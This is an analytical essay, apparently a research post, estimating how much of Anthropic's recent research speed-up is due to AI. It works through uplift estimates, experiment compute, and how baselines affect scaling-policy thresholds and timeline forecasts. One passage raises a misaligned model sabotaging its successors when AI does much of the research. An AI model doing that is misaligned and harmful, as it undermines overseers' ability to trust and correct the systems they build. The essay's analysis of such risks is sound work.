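METR guesses that a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain, according to Bot Mutiny. Lorica reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Cotra similarly takes the finding to mean that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but that AI is probably the main reason it is still fast.

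Effects on a rate of progress multiply, so the simplest way to use the 80% is as AI's share of the logarithm of the speedup. Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, so AI contributes a factor of 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred. Everything else contributes a factor of 1.9^0.2, so the default rate is 1.14 times the old pace.

The same calculation works for February, when Dario Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's progress by 15–20%. If the company was already moving at 1.9 times its old pace, as the straight line on METR's chart implies, the default in February was about 1.6. The default would then have dropped by about 30% in eight months while AI's help grew by just enough to offset the drop, which would be quite a coincidence. If the pace was nearer 1.5 early in the year and reached 2 only recently,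 as dprkay suspects, the default fell only from about 1.3 to 1.15.

Reasoning training is the obvious candidate to explain why the default rose in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that it explains both Anthropic's speed-up and OpenAI's earlier one, and points out that the frontier didn't speed up twice and end up four times as fast. If the gain has lasted, the default could still be close to 1.9, with hardly any contribution from AI. AI seems to have contributed more than that, because even the low estimates of labour uplift discussed below imply some effect. But the similarity between the two companies' speed-ups is a good reason to doubt that AI's share is as high as 80%.

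METR is confident that training compute grew no faster, which rules out the simplest alternative to AI as the cause of the acceleration. But Anthropic may have hired faster, bought more practice tasks for its models, run more experiments, or moved a larger share of its training compute to reinforcement learning.

### More experiments

Tadepalli argues that it almost certainly did, because faster researchers make extra experiments more worthwhile. The argument uses a version of the production function that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in a post for Redwood Research:

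rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, an extra unit of experiment compute (E) adds K^0.55 times as much progress as before. The company should then add compute until another unit is worth only what it costs. If the cost per unit stays the same, that happens when E has also grown K-fold. Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K times, as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

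Applying this to METR's estimate splits the 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute, and leaves the other 20% unexplained. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on the particular equation. That is true of the company's incentive to restore the old ratio of labour to compute, because in any formula where doubling both inputs doubles progress, the value of extra compute depends only on that ratio. But the size of the split depends on the exponents. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give AI 24% and 56% respectively.

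The argument weakens if extra compute gets more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it. The company can rent more chips, perhaps at rising prices, or take them from training and paying customers. In the same model, if the cost of an extra unit doubles each time experiment compute doubles, labour's share of the combined gain rises from 55% to 78%. If the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, the share reaches 80%, and METR's figure could be right even if experiment compute explained all of the remaining 20%.

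Slow reallocation has a similar effect. Suppose software progress is now 2.5 times as fast as before, and only labour and experiments have changed. If the company has fully adjusted, its researchers are 2.5 times as productive and use 2.5 times as much experiment compute as they otherwise would. AI's share of the acceleration is 80% if they are 3.8 times as productive but use only 1.5 times as much compute, which would mean the company has made less than a third of the worthwhile adjustment, measured in logarithms.

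AI companies constantly think about how to allocate compute, so they are unlikely to have failed to adjust out of neglect. Physical limits would better explain a failure to adjust. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. A company in that position could at most double its experiments, even if it turned away every customer, and running 2.5 times as many would take many more chips than it had planned for. Some adjustment surely happened, but a 1.5-fold increase in experiments within a year seems easier to achieve than a 2.5-fold increase.

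To test Tadepalli's argument, outsiders would need records of AI companies' compute use that go back to before October 2025 and separate experiments from final training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### Does compute bought because of AI belong in the default?

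If Anthropic bought compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, the default rate of progress excludes that compute's contribution. Progress from experiments run on that compute counts as part of the AI-caused speed-up, even though it came partly from having more chips.

On this accounting, Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80% could describe the same events. METR may already have credited AI with the experiments that AI made worthwhile. The difference matters a good deal for the default:

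| What counts as AI's contribution | AI-caused speed-up | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labour only (44%) | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| Extra labour and half of the extra experiments (62%) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Extra labour and all of the extra experiments (80%) | 1.67 | 1.14 |

The middle row allows for experiments that Anthropic would have run anyway. Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast, so it would have bought more chips even if its researchers had never used a coding agent, and those chips count toward the default rate of progress.

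Estimates of AI's contribution also need to be corrected for chips taken from other uses. If Anthropic moved compute from training runs to experiments because AI had made experiments more valuable, its training runs would have been larger without AI, so AI's net contribution is smaller than the gain from the experiments. METR's finding that training compute grew no faster is consistent with this, since it could have grown faster without the shift.

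### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Another way to check the 80% figure is to calculate how much faster researchers would have to be and compare that with how much faster they are. Cotra starts by assuming that overall progress is twice as fast and that AI is responsible for all of the increase.

Cotra estimates that software must move 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. This range fits two common assumptions about software's share of past progress. If the share was half, software must move three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it was two thirds, software must move 2.5 times as fast. Squaring Cotra's wider range of 2 to 3 gives the labour uplift of 4 to 9, which assumes that labour and experiments matter equally.

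The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that the uplift needed by now may be about 10, but calls the number very uncertain.

Round numbers can reproduce the 10. Suppose research effort (labour and experiments combined) used to triple every year, and software has been moving at twice its old pace for five months. Researchers now face problems they would otherwise have reached five months later, when they would have had 3^(5/12), or 1.6, times as much effort available. Staying at double the old pace therefore takes 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 times the usual effort, and 3.2 squared is about 10.

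That is the low end of Cotra's range for software. At 2.5 times the old pace for five months, the uplift needed is about 25. If software had moved that fast for the whole year since October 2025, the uplift needed would be about 170, and nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift close to that. So either ideas get harder to find more slowly than this calculation assumes, or something made improvements easier to find during the year. Reasoning training could have done that by giving researchers a new set of easy problems. Before late 2025, Anthropic may have had fewer easy problems to work on.

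Greenblatt's April estimate is lower because it gives labour a weight of 0.55, assumes that software supplied two thirds of progress, and leaves out diminishing returns. Doubling overall progress then requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3 (2.5^(1/0.55)). Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model, which descends from the work behind AI 2027, to require an uplift of about 8.

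The weight on labour matters far more than these differences suggest. With the alternative weights that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, the figure of 5.3 becomes 3.7 or 21.

### What the staff say

Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the 10 that the calculation requires. The match is less impressive than it looks because the staff's figure is for the internal models they use today, whereas the 10 is for the earlier research that produced the models on METR's chart, when AI help was weaker.

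The reports from earlier in the year were much lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks its other well-known figure, the eightfold rise in lines of code, almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Producing four times as much isn't the same as a labour uplift of four. Greenblatt separates several things that people might mean by such a number:

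- how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to make up for losing AI
- how many times larger the company would have to be
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does

Only the first of these is labour uplift as the calculations use it. The second is higher, because adding people helps less than making the same people faster. The third is often much higher, because AI makes it worthwhile to do things nobody would have done by hand. If a researcher has a model draw twenty charts when two would have been enough, last week's work would have taken far longer without AI, but the extra eighteen charts may have added very little.

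In April, Greenblatt guessed that the true labour uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR (2026) was also sceptical of Anthropic's surveys, and its May review of the company's February risk report found that the survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

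However, Greenblatt's estimate may have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below the 1.67 times that METR's findings imply.

Still, the gap between 4 and 1.55 suggests a rough discount for the newer reports. If staff still overstate their uplift by the same factor, a reported 12 becomes about 4.7. If the exaggeration grows with the size of the gain, so that the true figure is the same fraction of the reported one on a logarithmic scale, 12 becomes 2.2. In Greenblatt's model, these uplifts make overall progress 1.9 and 1.4 times as fast. The higher figure would explain all of Anthropic's acceleration and put the default at 1.0, while the lower one would put it at about 1.4.

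METR's randomised trial falls within the same range. Researchers in it worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast as with no AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast as with no AI on that task. Other research probably gains less, since AI helps most with well-defined engineering.

### Redoing the steps with a lower default

Now suppose Anthropic's default pace has dropped by 30%, to 0.7 times the old pace, while its observed pace has doubled. AI must then have made overall progress nearly 2.9 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The labour uplift needed for this depends on which part of the default shrank. The table is based on the assumptions that experiment compute gets no extra boost from AI and that ideas are no harder to find than they would have been at the old pace.

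| Software's share of old progress, weight on labour | Default 1.0 | Default 0.7, software and training compute shrink equally | Default 0.7, software takes the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, 0.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Two thirds, 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| Two thirds, 0.5 | 6.3 | 14 | 21 |
| Half, 0.5 | 9 | 22 | 56 |

For example, if the table's calculation uses Greenblatt's weights and both parts shrink equally, training compute's contribution falls from 0.33 to 0.23 and software's from 0.67 to 0.47. Software has to supply the remaining 1.77 of the total of 2, so AI must make software progress 3.8 times as fast (1.77/0.47), and 3.8^(1/0.55) is about 11.

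On the available evidence, a default of 0.7 isn't believable if experiment compute only stayed on trend. Every number in the last two columns is above the discounted figures, which run from about 2 to 5, and would be higher still after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Someone who accepts what staff now report without discounting it could accept the lower default, because an uplift of 11 is below those reports.

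AI could still explain the acceleration if Anthropic increased experiment compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects. The uplift needed would then equal the software speed-up, whatever the weights on labour and compute. With Greenblatt's two-thirds share for software and a default rate of 0.7, the uplift needed is 3.8 to 4.5, which is within the range of the discounted reports. But experiment compute would also have to be about four times what it would have been without AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If experiment compute grew at the same rate, it would hardly have grown without AI, which is hard to believe given the company's rapidly rising revenue.

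A default slightly above the old pace is easier to reconcile with the reports. If the default is 1.15 times the old pace and the whole increase is in software, Greenblatt's weights require an uplift of 3.7 with experiment compute on trend, or 2.0 with a full expansion. Both are plausible given the discounted reports, and METR's 80% implies about the same default. The agreement with the reports isn't strong confirmation, because the discount rests on one person's guess in April about how much staff exaggerate.

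### If AI did less, research got easier

Davidson describes AI research as a loop in which higher scores on the capability index lead to more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the scores again. METR's findings are relevant to each step.

Davidson's largest update is on how much labour a given rise in scores provides. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and Davidson had expected so large an increase in labour to require a much larger rise.

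The result is weaker evidence on whether labour can raise total effort without more compute. If extra labour barely helped unless compute growth also sped up, Anthropic couldn't have doubled its pace mainly through AI while training compute stayed on trend. But the result doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Nor does it show how much progress would slow if training runs stopped growing and scale-dependent algorithms stopped appearing. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

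The remaining factor is how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Davidson now thinks it produces a bit more than expected, but the less of the speed-up someone attributes to AI, the more they have to raise their estimate of this factor.

For example, someone who thinks AI made Anthropic only 1.2 times as fast still has to explain the remaining factor of about 1.6 in the 1.9-fold acceleration. If staff and experiments stayed on trend, the same research effort must now produce about 1.6 times as much overall progress as it used to, which puts the default rate well above the old pace. The view that AI's help is this small is therefore inconsistent with the view that the default has fallen to 0.7 times the old pace, because together they imply that Anthropic is moving at 0.84 times its old pace, not 1.9 times.

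Doubting AI's role also doesn't make runaway progress much less likely. If research effort brings more progress than people thought, AI systems that eventually do all the research will also get more from theirs, provided the higher returns last until then.

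## What does the choice of baseline change in safety thresholds and timeline forecasts?

The choice of baseline can decide whether an AI company treats a doubling of its research speed as a warning sign, and it can move a forecast date by more than two years. Anthropic now counts progress as dramatically accelerated only if it is double both of two baselines, so a fall in the default rate never makes the threshold easier to reach. In forecasts, a lower default rate delays later milestones, but the choice of which past years to use often moves the date more.

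### The baselines in company rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and contains the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Either of two conditions meets its threshold for automated AI research. The first, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, needs no baseline. The second is "double the rate of progress" compared with "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, where "extended" means over at least three model generations.

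Automation, rather than hiring or extra compute, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Cotra's summary of the rule mentions the fastest past rate but not the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. Leaving out the second rate affects whether Anthropic counts as having crossed the threshold.

Several of Anthropic's plans depend on the threshold. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The threshold is also meant to match the policy's definition of a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic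 risk.

The baseline used to be a fixed period. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared one year's growth in effective compute with the average from early 2018 to early 2024, which the company put at roughly 35-fold a year. Doubling that pace meant growth of about 1,200-fold in a year. The policy of February 2026 described the threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April in response to reader feedback. The current policy gives the example of ninefold growth becoming 81-fold. The ninefold figure is only an example, but it shows how much the growth required for a doubling depends on the baseline.

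Google DeepMind and OpenAI have used historical baselines in their safety frameworks. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The September version refers only to historical rates. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level for AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. A lower level is based on how much AI helps researchers compared with how they worked in 2024.

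| Rule | Baseline | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Average pace, early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Both the expected pace and the fastest extended pace without significant AI help | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Pace from 2020 to 2024 | 2, as an example |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Historical pace | None given |
| OpenAI "critical" level, April 2025 | Pace in 2024 | 5 |

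The multiples are comparable only if they refer to the same years. METR's time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024 on the newer tasks. Doubling the rate since 2019 would require the horizon to double every 98 days, and METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is already close. Doubling the rate since 2024 would require it to double every 45 days. OpenAI's fivefold multiple is also harder to reach than it looks, because its baseline, 2024, was a fast year.

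### When AI's help doesn't raise the pace

The next table shows when progress would count as a doubling under three rules. The old pace is 1.0, which is also assumed to be the fastest extended pace without much AI help. Under the first rule, progress must be twice as fast as it used to be. Under the second, it must be twice as fast as it would be without AI. The third rule, Anthropic's, requires both.

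| Default now | Observed pace | AI-caused speed-up | Twice the old pace? | Twice the default? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.14 | 1.9 | 1.7 | No | No | No |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No | Yes | No |

In the last row, AI has doubled the pace of research, but the default pace has halved, so the two effects cancel out. A company measuring against a fixed historical baseline would see no acceleration.

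In the changelog to its July policy, Anthropic considers the case where progress is constant or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI, and decides not to count it toward its threshold. It argues that such a trend could well continue rather than accelerate, as long as deceleration from other causes kept offsetting AI's contribution. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI progress speeds up the research that produces more AI progress, but admits that this has been hard to turn into a usable rule.

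This is a reasonable choice if the danger is that capabilities will improve too quickly for people to adapt. At a steady pace, governments and safety researchers have as much time as they had before. But a steady pace that depends on AI is less stable than the same pace without AI, because progress can jump as soon as the default rate stops falling.

The risk of relying on AI for research depends on more than the pace of progress. If AI does half the work needed to keep progress steady, a misaligned model has more chances to sabotage its successors than it would if people did that work. Anthropic's policy takes this risk into account with a separate threshold for AI systems that it relies on heavily and gives wide access to. Still, a company that reported its AI-caused speed-up alongside its overall pace would reveal a growing dependence on AI that neither an old trend line nor Anthropic's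 combined rule would show.

Outsiders can't easily check a counterfactual baseline. An analyst can test whether Anthropic has doubled its old pace using model scores and dates, but testing whether it has doubled the pace it would have had without AI also requires information about hiring, experiments and how much researchers benefit from AI. Even people with access to those records disagree. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

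### Which past pace is the fastest?

A historical baseline leaves room for judgement too, especially if it uses the fastest extended pace. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace with the *average* from March 2024 to October 2025. If the company's fastest three model generations in that period improved 10% faster than the average, the ratio drops to 1.7. Choosing the fastest of several noisy stretches also tends to exaggerate the baseline, because the stretch that appears fastest is often one whose pace was overestimated.

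Anthropic would face a much higher bar if it included other companies' past progress, especially OpenAI's since 2024.

It is also unclear when the years without significant AI help ended. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI, though it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had since continued. If the faster pace lasted for three model generations before AI's contribution became significant, then on a literal reading that pace would become the new baseline, and Anthropic would have to reach 3.8 times its old pace to cross the threshold. Judging by its November decision, the company apparently doesn't read its own rule this way.

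### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models and activities as of 15 July. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, so the factor is measured against a counterfactual baseline.

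METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to the private version of the report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative way to report the 1.97 it had calculated from one leading indicator. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then, according to Zinner.

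The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible error in the baseline. If the indicator compares Anthropic's pace with its pace without AI, lowering that baseline by 1.5% would bring the result to 2, and raising it by 10% would reduce the result to about 1.8. Neither change would show whether Anthropic had also doubled its fastest past pace, which the policy requires.

In August, Anthropic described the threshold as a potential early warning rather than evidence that the danger had arrived. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the danger Anthropic means is self-reinforcing progress in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. How early the warning comes depends on the baseline. If effective compute normally grows 16-fold a year, doubling that pace means 256-fold growth, which is still below the dangerous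 range, since a thousandfold increase requires 2.5 times the normal pace. With the 35-fold baseline in the 2025 policy, a doubled pace would already be inside that range.

Cotra argues from METR's October assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. This is fair if the baseline is Anthropic's old pace and 1.9 times that pace is close enough to double. But the policy also requires twice the pace expected without AI. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, the pace without AI would be around 1.14 times the old pace, and Anthropic would have to reach about 2.3 times the old pace. On those central estimates, its October pace was about 17% too low, though the uncertainty is large enough that Cotra could still be right.

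A few days later, on 10 November, Anthropic itself said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, Zinner reports. It had warned prospective investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, it had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

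The two documents are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act when it expects a doubling. This is sensible because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research behind them has happened. METR's central estimates also suggest that Anthropic didn't need to make an especially bold forecast. From a pace of 1.9, it would need to speed up by another 5% to double its old pace, or by 20% to double a default of 1.14.

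A threshold that depends on forecast acceleration also depends on a forecast of the default rate of progress. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the evidence that METR couldn't describe because of redactions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic expects the default rate to stay constant, or whether it compared the expected pace with a default at all.

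Relying only on a capability index could also delay the warning. The August report covers an internal system called Model 2, which scores just 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. Mowshowitz puts that at about a month of progress. Anthropic also tests whether models can find the causes of problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. The test has weaknesses (Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably), but it doesn't require an estimate of the default rate.

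### The survey on a threefold acceleration

METR's August 2025 pilot survey shows how an ambiguous baseline can affect a forecast. The formal question was how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median answer was 20% among the eight experts and 8% among the ten superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments.

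METR defined effective compute by asking how much more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Participants had to judge whether two models performed equally well by imagining a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value. METR acknowledges that some participants still seem to have understood the concepts differently.

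In its simpler description of a threefold acceleration, METR used the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 as the baseline. That period includes much of the faster progress that began in 2024, while the formal question's baseline ends before the speedup.

The time-horizon trend gives a rough idea of how much the choice of baseline matters. The analysis *METR Time Horizons* put growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, which is 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute sped up by the same proportion, three times the pre-2024 pace would be only 1.4 times the recent pace, while three times the average pace from late 2022 to August 2025 would be about 2.3 times the recent pace. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities that the pace will triple, because they have different baseline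 years in mind.

Neither version requires an estimate of the default rate, since both concern total progress. But forecasters still need one to judge how much AI would have to contribute. METR observed that maintaining the existing pace already required potentially unsustainable growth in investment. If the default fell to 0.7 times the baseline pace, AI would have to make progress 4.3 times as fast as the default to reach three times the baseline.

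The participants mostly expected any acceleration to come from better training after the pretraining stage, rather than from faster growth in physical compute. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their median forecasts rose to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, a much larger change for the superforecasters. With so few participants, these figures are better evidence of which assumptions people disagree about than of how likely the acceleration is.

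The formal question is also stricter than a single measurement of the current pace because it covers two years. Progress at twice the baseline rate for two years gives four years' worth of progress, short of the six required. If the pace started at twice the baseline in January 2027 and rose steadily, it would have to reach four times the baseline by the end of 2028 to average three times.

### The AI Futures model's starting pace

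The AI Futures Project, whose researchers include Kokotajlo and Lifland, forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version of its forecasting model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this milestone would require.

In December 2025, the model's median estimate for the current doubling time of the time horizon was 5.5 months (about 167 days), almost the same as the 165 days in METR's trend for models since 2023 on its older tasks.

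A simplified calculation shows how much the starting pace matters. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and estimates when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This target is illustrative and is not the AI Futures Project's requirement for Automated Coder. The calculation ignores any further speed-up from AI, and the last column assumes the pace falls by 30% at the start of 2027.

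| Starting pace | Doubling time | Date at a steady pace | Date if the pace falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | June 2030 | December 2031 |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 | 5.5 months | October 2029 | January 2031 |
| METR, models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | December 2028 | October 2029 |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | June 2028 | February 2029 |
| METR, models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | December 2027 | May 2028 |

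The choice of starting pace moves the date by two and a half years, while a 30% fall in the default rate delays it by five to 18 months. The fall adds 43% to whatever time remains, so it delays later forecasts more. Slower compute growth therefore matters less for a forecast of 2028 than for one of 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, soon after the model came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved about as much. The simplified calculation gives similar dates for doubling times of 5.5 and 3.6 months, but this doesn't validate either forecast, because the real model has a different target and includes AI's growing help with research.

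### What a lower default does to the model

Overestimating past growth in effective compute has little effect on a forecast built this way. If effective compute grew 16-fold a year while the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, each doubling took a 3.6-fold increase in effective compute. If it grew only tenfold a year, each doubling took a 2.9-fold increase. The forecaster would have overestimated both the annual growth and the increase still needed, and the two errors cancel out as long as growth continues at its past rate.

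A future fall in the default rate doesn't cancel out in this way. If training compute, experiments or hiring grow more slowly than before, the required amount of effective compute stays the same but takes longer to reach. But if the model's projections already include slower growth in those inputs, subtracting another 30% for a lower default rate would count the slowdown twice.

Forecasters could also double count AI's past contribution. Suppose the 1.7-fold speed-up in the AI Futures Project's Q3.5 update, from autumn 2026, applied to the whole industry throughout the period behind METR's latest trend. Without AI, the horizon would then have doubled about every six months instead of every 3.6 months. Six months is slightly slower than the model assumed in December 2025. A forecaster who entered 3.6 months as the default and then applied the 1.7-fold speed-up again would have the horizon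 doubling about every two months.

The assumption is probably too strong, because METR's estimate covers one company and describes October 2026 rather than an average over the trend. The industry's default doubling time is more likely between 3.6 and six months. Even so, a forecast that also adds a speedup from AI can't simply replace the model's older starting pace with the recent trend.

In August, *Uplift and Revenue*, an AI Futures Project update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, added forecasting methods based on those two measures. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier. If a forecaster infers uplift from the measured pace of progress, a lower default rate implies that AI already helps more, which places today's systems closer to Automated Coder, but it would also slow the remaining progress. If the forecaster instead takes uplift from trials or surveys, a lower default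 doesn't change the starting point and only makes the forecast date later.

The most aggressive forecasts assume that the recent acceleration will compound. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

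The cause of last year's increase affects how far such an extrapolation can go. If the whole 1.9-fold increase repeats, next year's pace will be 3.6 times the old one. If AI contributed a factor of 1.67 and only that part repeats, it will be 3.2 times the old pace. Attributing a fifth of the acceleration to other causes therefore makes the extrapolation only slightly less alarming. A more serious doubt is whether AI's contribution can grow by another two thirds in a year, which depends on whether each increase in capability keeps adding as much to research as the last.

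### Forecasts that hold compute constant

Some forecasters hold compute constant to find out whether AI could keep speeding up its own development through better software alone. Forethought's forecast of a software intelligence explosion does this. Slower growth in the chip supply can't lower the default rate of progress there, because the forecaster has already set compute growth to zero.

Suppose software and training compute each supplied half of the old pace of progress. If AI makes software progress three times as fast, overall progress is 2 times the old pace if training compute keeps growing and 1.5 times if it stops. With a tenfold software speed-up, the figures are 5.5 and 5, a difference of 9%. Forecasts that hold training compute constant therefore differ most from others in the early stages, when AI has only modestly accelerated software. Holding experiment compute constant too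 would widen the gap, because any given software speed-up would be harder to reach.

The early stages are also when companies have to decide whether they have crossed a threshold. If training compute stays constant, AI would have to make software progress four times as fast to double the overall pace relative to the old trend. Compared with the counterfactual baseline, which is progress without AI, the overall pace would double as soon as software progress doubled. Someone using the old trend would report no acceleration at that point.
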